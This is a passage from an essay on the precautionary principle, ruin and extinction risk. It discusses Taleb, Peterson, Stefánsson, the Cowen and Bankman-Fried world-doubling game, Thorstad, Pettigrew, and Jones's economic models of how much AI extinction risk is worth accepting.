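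But harmless crops would produce the same record, and the principle covers risks that people merely suspect. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a hazard is real, and that if it is real, each exposure carries a fixed risk. The chance of ruin then approaches 1%, not certainty, as exposures accumulate. The authors' example of the danger of monoculture also fits their case poorly, because the potatoes in the nineteenth-century famine were not genetically modified. They do worry about conventional monocultures too, but they think the long evolutionary history of traditional crops provides some assurance.

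The wider dispute over these crops is about who should bear the burden of proof. *European Court of Justice ruling regarding new genetic engineering methods scientifically justified*, a 2018 commentary, defends precautionary regulation against the view that governments should intervene only after conclusive proof of harm. Peterson (2007), in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*, sees no fundamental difference between using the principle to abolish modified food and using it to abolish clinical trials or mobile phones. Taleb and his co-authors have a good answer on clinical trials, which endanger a few volunteers rather than a whole population. Their answer is less convincing for crops, because it assumes that a crop's effects could be ruinous as well as widespread.

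### Infinite costs and the dangers of inaction

More generally, if ruin counts as an infinite loss, we can't use expected loss to rank options that all carry some chance of ruin. A 1% chance of ruin and a 50% chance of ruin both have an infinite expected loss, yet anyone would prefer the first.

Taleb and colleagues reply that some risks are so small that we can treat them as zero, since the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. Some options would then carry no risk of ruin. But they also hold that any uncertainty about whether a probability is zero makes the expected harm infinite. They therefore have to ignore some tiny probabilities while letting others outweigh any benefit, and treating ruin as infinite harm gives no way to decide which to ignore. Their method of adding up harm over time has another problem, because it would also make a benefit that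 lasted forever infinite.

*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) summarizes another common objection, that precautionary measures can themselves do harm, so a strong version of the principle would forbid them too. In the debate over genetically modified crops, the usual example of such harm is famine. *The Precautionary Principle* (2014) compares that argument to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. It favors cutting the production of ethanol, which was using over 40% of the US corn crop. It also suggests ordinary vitamin fortification as an alternative to golden rice, which is modified to supply a precursor of vitamin A. In general, it favors removing the source of a danger over adding a new intervention.

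This is a good reply where a safer alternative exists, but it is weaker against a danger that people can't remove by stopping something. Pandemics are among the paper's examples of fat-tailed risks, and some measures against a pandemic could have systemic effects of their own. If acting and waiting both carry some chance of ruin, a government has to compare the two chances.

### Putting catastrophe first

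A government could stop treating catastrophe as infinitely bad and still put avoiding it first, by always choosing the option least likely to cause one. Peterson thinks this is also a mistake. In 2006 he proved that a weak form of the precautionary principle is inconsistent with three conditions he regards as basic to rational choice, and his 2007 article summarizes the result. One condition requires a complete and consistent ranking of the options, another requires preferring an option that is never worse and sometimes better, and the third, which is the crucial one, concerns trade-offs.

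Suppose a drug gives some patients a headache, gives others a fever and very occasionally kills someone. Making fever slightly more likely relative to headache would make the drug slightly worse. Under Peterson's trade-off condition, some reduction in the chance of death would exactly make up for this, so the drug with both changes would be as good as the original. But the precautionary principle requires us to prefer the changed drug because it is less likely to kill, and it cannot be both better than the original and exactly as good.

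Peterson would give up the precautionary principle, while Boyer-Kassem would give up the trade-off, because people call an outcome catastrophic when they think ordinary benefits can't make up for it. Boyer-Kassem adds that the theorem assumes a decision-maker can list the possible outcomes, but nobody had listed some of the worst environmental surprises, such as the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer. Peterson defended his result in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017), and Boyer-Kassem repeated his objections in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017). Boyer-Kassem has the stronger argument on the main point, because the theorem proves that absolute priority for avoiding catastrophe is incompatible with trade-offs that defenders of that priority already reject.

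Peterson still thinks precaution should guide what we believe. In March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London became critically ill after researchers gave them all a new antibody at almost the same time. He argues that the researchers should have presumed the drug dangerous until they had evidence that it was safe, which would have led them to space out the doses. Taleb and his co-authors would probably also recommend spacing out the doses, but because they want people to innovate in ways that keep each mistake small.

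Many defenders of precaution want to give priority to avoiding catastrophe, except when the risk is very small. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2018), the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson proves that such exceptions cause trouble if the precautionary rule also allows some trade-offs. Someone who ignores small differences in catastrophic risk may prefer X to Y and Y to Z, but not X to Z. Someone who ignores every risk below a threshold may approve each chemical in a large set but have to reject the set as a whole, even if the chemicals don't interact. This is the problem of repeated exposure in another form. Regulators could avoid it only by assessing together everything they will ever consider, which Stefánsson points out is not feasible.

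Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches proposed a rule in 2021 that makes no exceptions. As Stefánsson explains in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, the rule gives every outcome two scores. The first is −1 for a catastrophe and 0 for anything else, so its expected value is minus the probability of catastrophe. The second is an ordinary utility. A government using the rule picks the option with the highest expected first score and uses the second only to break ties. It therefore prefers a 1% chance of catastrophe to a 50% chance, which solves the ranking problem without giving any outcome an infinitely negative value. *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (2023), by Daniel Steel and Bartha, extends the approach to cases with several catastrophic risks at once.

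The drawback of this rule is that the smallest difference in catastrophic risk outweighs any benefit. Before the first run of the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, a few critics feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. A safety review by CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, found no danger, because nature had already produced similar collisions many times. But Stefánsson doubts that anyone could justifiably put the chance at exactly zero, and under the rule any chance above zero would have been enough to cancel the experiment.

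If the rule ignored risks below a cutoff, the experiment could go ahead, but one more dissenting scientist might push the estimate above the cutoff and reverse the decision. Making the cutoff vague avoids that sudden jump but creates new problems. A government might accept a series of small increases in risk, each in exchange for more wealth, and end up with an option it ranks below the one it started from. Or it might reach a point where the rule permits none of its options.

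Bartha and DesRoches defend the rule mainly by arguing that it accurately captures how precautionary reasoning works in real cases. They also make the practical argument that minimizing the chance of catastrophe may work better when nobody can estimate the probabilities and values well enough for an ordinary calculation. Stefánsson accepts that this may often be true. He also finds a sharp line more plausible for human extinction than for the number of patients who need intensive care, where one extra patient would turn a tolerable outcome into a catastrophe.

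## What the argument says about human extinction

### One humanity

Taleb also puts human extinction in a category of its own. In *Skin in the Game* he ranks kinds of ruin by how much is lost, from one person's death to the loss of a family, a tribe, humanity and the living world. Every person eventually dies and is replaced by others, but nothing would replace humanity. Taleb and colleagues therefore leave people free to gamble with their own farms, but call it an "inappropriate ego trip" to equate risking one's life with risking civilization.

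In *This is Nassim Taleb Week*, Kling quotes a podcast in which Taleb makes the same point about crossing the street. Taleb says the risk is trivial for him because his life expectancy isn't infinite, but it would be a problem if humanity had to cross. Suppose a crossing carries a one in 100 million chance of death. Someone with 40 years left loses about 13 seconds of life on average. If humanity took the same chance of extinction and would otherwise last another million years, it would lose just over three and a half days on average.

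This multiplies a probability by the years at stake, so it is an expected value. The ranking therefore doesn't require objecting to averages, but it does depend on how long humanity would otherwise last.

*High risk, low reward* (2023), a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, opens with two wars that Derek Parfit imagined in 1984. One kills 99% of humanity and the other kills everyone. Parfit thought the second many times worse, because it also prevents all the lives that would have followed. If ten billion people are alive and a trillion more would have lived, the second war ends or prevents about 100 times as many lives as the first. This difference is very large but finite, so Parfit's comparison doesn't have the problem with infinite harm that the 2014 precautionary principle has.

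In Taleb's casino, the 29th gambler can still play after the 28th goes bust. But there is only one humanity, so nobody can pool the risk of extinction as an insurer would. Nobody would be left to learn from it either. Taleb and colleagues say that "local failure serves as information for improvement", whereas global failure does not.

The expected value is still meaningful even though there is only one humanity. A government can weigh extinction by its probability, as the wader weighs drowning before a single crossing. The harder problem is estimating that probability, because there is no record of how many past humanities died out.

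### Double or nothing with the world

In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a leading donor in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources it has. According to the Conversations with Tyler transcript, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, Bankman-Fried said he felt very strongly that a utilitarian should be neutral about risks to social welfare. Cowen then asked whether he would play, and keep playing, a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears.

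Bankman-Fried asked to assume that the two Earths could not interact, because otherwise people from the first might have settled the second anyway. He also wondered how anyone could know the odds were as stated. With those caveats, he agreed to play. When Cowen suggested that repeated play would lead him into nonexistence, he replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

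Each round multiplies the expected number of worlds by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten rounds the expected number is 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22 worlds, with a 0.12% chance of having 1,024 worlds and a 99.88% chance of having none.

Taleb's game of Russian roulette for a million dollars a shot had a natural stopping point, because each shot added the same prize while putting a growing total at risk. Here the prize grows with the stake, so another round always raises the expected value. Stopping after eleven rounds is better than stopping after ten, stopping after twelve is better still, and so on without end. Yet never stopping has an expected value of zero, because the chance of survival tends to zero. Someone who wants only to maximize the expected number of worlds therefore has no best plan.

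The case for accepting a single round is that people on a second Earth would matter as much as people on this one. If value adds up across worlds, a 51% chance of gaining a world outweighs a 49% chance of losing one. But losing would kill billions of people who never agreed to play, whereas nobody suffers if the second Earth never exists. The game also only breaks even at 50%, so if the 51% estimate were one percentage point too high, there would be no reason to play.

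A player could also refuse because extra worlds add less and less value. On a logarithmic scale, having no worlds is infinitely bad, so a player should accept only if doubling is certain. A bounded scale, on which value can never exceed some ceiling, is less extreme. Suppose that w worlds have a value of w ÷ (w + 1). One world is then worth 1/2 and two are worth 2/3, so a player should accept only if the chance of doubling is above 75%. The required chance rises to 83% in the second round and 90% in the third.

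A bounded scale has its own problem. On this scale, the thousandth inhabited world adds only about a millionth to the total. The importance of saving Earth would then depend on how many inhabited worlds already existed in distant galaxies, and that number seems irrelevant to the people living here.

The game would also be much less dangerous if each Earth had its own toss. Let r be the chance that one Earth and all its copies eventually disappear. Then r = 0.49 + 0.51r², and the relevant solution is 49/51, so a single Earth and its copies would have about a 4% chance of never all disappearing. Starting with a hundred Earths would raise that chance to 98%. In Cowen's game, all the worlds depend on the same toss, however many there are, so the chance of lasting forever is zero.

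FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. The careers organization 80,000 Hours (2022) had interviewed Bankman-Fried that February, and its host later clarified his own views on diminishing returns and risk aversion. Cowen's game was about worlds rather than money, so the bankruptcy does not settle what to do in it. Even a donor who counts every life equally should be cautious with money if a second billion dollars would do less good than the first.

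### How long humanity can last at a constant risk

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at "one in six: Russian roulette". An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Ord gives the figure only for the coming century, but suppose that the same risk applied in every century and that every such catastrophe meant extinction. The expected number of further centuries that humanity would survive is

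5/6 + (5/6)² + (5/6)³ + … = 5

If people removed this century's risk but left the later ones alone, humanity would be sure of this century and could expect five more after it, a gain of one century. If humanity took Taleb's one in 100 million chance of extinction, it would lose less than three minutes on average with a life expectancy of 500 years, and three and a half days with a life expectancy of a million years.

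Thorstad uses this model against people who believe both that existential risk is high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. If r is the risk per century and v the value of a century, the future is worth v(1 − r) ÷ r. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv, whatever the initial risk. Halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk are both worth half the value of a century, because a higher risk leaves more to remove but a shorter future to save, and the two effects cancel.

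A future that keeps improving adds less to the value of reducing extinction risk than one might expect. Suppose that the value of each century grows with the square of its number, so that the tenth century is 100 times as valuable as the first. With a 20% risk per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is still worth only 4.5 times as much as the present century. With a 0.2% risk, it would be worth almost 50,000 times as much. Thorstad accepts that a century of everyone's lives is worth a great deal, but denies that its value is astronomical.

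The main reply is that we live in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils". New technology has given humanity the means to destroy itself, but the risk may fall to a very low level if people learn to control that technology. The table shows how many centuries of human existence Thorstad finds would be gained by cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
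|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Reducing this century's extinction risk brings a large gain only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. If the risk is Ord's one in six per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that, removing all of this century's risk would be worth about 139 centuries, compared with one century if the risk stayed at one in six.

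Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. Ord and Sagan hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds little explanation of how this would reduce the risk by a large factor. He argues that even if the largest countries united into one actor, that actor would have at most about twenty times as much reason to reduce the risk.

Thorstad thinks more highly of an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which richer societies spend more on safety because extra consumption matters less to them. But in the model, the danger comes from consumption, whereas most people who think the risk is high worry about technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since a system that could deflect asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them toward it. Thorstad leaves open whether advanced AI might end the dangerous period, for example by putting one actor in charge of managing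 the risks.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, suggests that a constant risk might be much lower than he supposes. The economist Nicholas Stern used a figure of 0.1% a year, and Yew-Kwang Ng thought this at least ten times too high. Humanity could expect 999 more years at Stern's rate and 9,999 at a tenth of it. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should expect about 5,500 years. Averaging the rates first, to get 0.055%, would give only about 1,800. This repeats the mistake of averaging the river's depth before working out the harm, except that here it makes the future look too short.

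The same point weakens Thorstad's argument. He is right that nobody has shown the risk will fall, but his opponents need only a reasonable chance that it will. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Ord's risk falls to 0.1% after two centuries and a 90% chance that it never falls. Removing this century's risk is then worth about 15 centuries on average. Almost all of that value comes from the unlikely case where the risk falls, much as a few lucky gamblers account for most of the mean in the 50%/40% coin game. People who distrust averages that depend on an unlikely success have reason to distrust this one, even though it favors protecting humanity.

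### When the future might be terrible

So far, extinction has been treated as the worst outcome. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) considers what happens if some outcomes are worse. He imagines a donor who can leave things as they are, give to a Happy Future Fund that lowers the risk of extinction, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that works toward a painless end to humanity. The chance of extinction in the next century starts at 1%, and either donation changes it by one in 100,000.

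A long happy future, with ten billion people living extremely well for a billion years, has a probability of one in 100,000. A miserable future that lasts as long, and is as bad as the happy one is good, has a probability of one in ten million. In almost all the remaining cases, the future is fairly good but far less valuable. Lowering the risk of extinction slightly raises the probability of every kind of survival by the same proportion. Since the happy future is 100 times more likely than the miserable one, the Happy Future Fund has the highest expected value. The donation adds the equivalent of about a billion years of very happy life.

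Pettigrew argues that a reasonable person need not maximize expected value. Many people would rather have 30 units of something good for certain than a 50% chance of 100, even if every unit is worth the same to them. Lara Buchak's theory of risk allows this by giving extra weight to bad outcomes. If p is the chance of doing at least as well as some outcome, a cautious person might use p² instead of p. The gamble is then worth 0.5² × 100 = 25 units, which is less than the certain 30.

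Under the same rule, the weight of the long happy future shrinks to one in ten billion, while the long miserable future has a weight of about two in ten million, roughly 2,000 times as much. The donor should therefore prefer the Quiet End Foundation, because extinction rules out the miserable future.

Pettigrew does not conclude that anyone should hasten extinction. He thinks many readers will instead reject one of the assumptions, such as the idea that the value of the future is its total happiness minus its total suffering. But the example shows that caution protects humanity only if extinction is the worst possible outcome, and a tyranny that lasted a billion years would also be ruin.

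His donor has too few options, however. The Quiet End Foundation raises the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 but lowers the chance of the miserable future by only about one in a trillion. A charity that reduced the chance of permanent tyranny by even slightly more than one in a trillion would do better by the same cautious standard, without killing anyone.

It is also unclear whose attitude to risk should count. Pettigrew considers using the donor's attitude or a combination of the attitudes of everyone affected. But most of those people have not been born, and the choice may determine who they are and how they feel about risk. The donor's caution is a weak reason to prevent billions of people from existing if most of them would probably have been glad to live.

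Handfield's *A good exit* also questions the value of indefinite survival. Humanity will not exist forever, so he asks what reasons there are to delay the end. He argues that the strongest reasons come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations, and that impartial reasons will probably come to favor an earlier end. His argument is about our distant descendants and gives no reason to accept a catastrophe now.

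### AI, growth and the risk worth taking

Taleb has not been among those who expect AI to cause extinction. In 2023 he said he did not think it was on track to eliminate life, and contrasted it with a pandemic, which people can see spreading. *Nassim Taleb Warns of Potential Market Crash and Bankruptcies* (2026) records his more recent warning, which is about software companies and the stock market. But if the precautionary principle he helped write covers genetically modified crops, it seems it should also cover advanced AI.

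The computer scientist Stuart Russell regards AI as a danger to human survival. Fortune (2026) reports his view that the heads of the main AI companies want to "disarm" but cannot do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. On Taleb's ranking, a company's ruin matters far less than humanity's, but an executive who stopped alone would accept the company's ruin without necessarily preventing human extinction.

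In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones calculates how much risk might be worth taking. He supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. Society can stop at any time, which ends both the growth and the risk. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times their annual consumption. Jones starts from a multiple of six, which rises as people get richer. How fast it rises depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

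With logarithmic utility, society reaches the limit after 40 years, when people consume 55 times as much as at the start and the accumulated risk of extinction is about 33%. If the utility curve bends more sharply, with relative risk aversion of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is up 57% and the accumulated risk is about 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the limit falls to five times consumption, and society should not start at all on either curve.

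With logarithmic utility, a one in three risk of extinction is worth taking here, but Cowen's game is not worth playing at any odds, because the two calculations value extinction differently. In Cowen's game, the utility of extinction is the logarithm of zero worlds, which is negative infinity. Jones gives extinction a utility of 0, compared with 6 for life at today's level of consumption, so it is a finite loss that large enough gains can outweigh.

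Under the more cautious curve, a year of life is worth 6 now on the same scale and could never be worth more than 7, even with unlimited consumption. A one-time chance at unlimited wealth would therefore justify at most a one in seven risk of extinction, whereas under logarithmic utility it would justify any risk short of certainty. Jones finds that people should accept much larger risks if AI would also help them live longer, because they would be trading lives for lives rather than for consumption.

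*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much it is worth spending to make AI safer. US agencies typically value preventing one death at around $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US economic output per head. The right amount also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In most of the cases Jones considers, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even if the lives of future generations are given no value.
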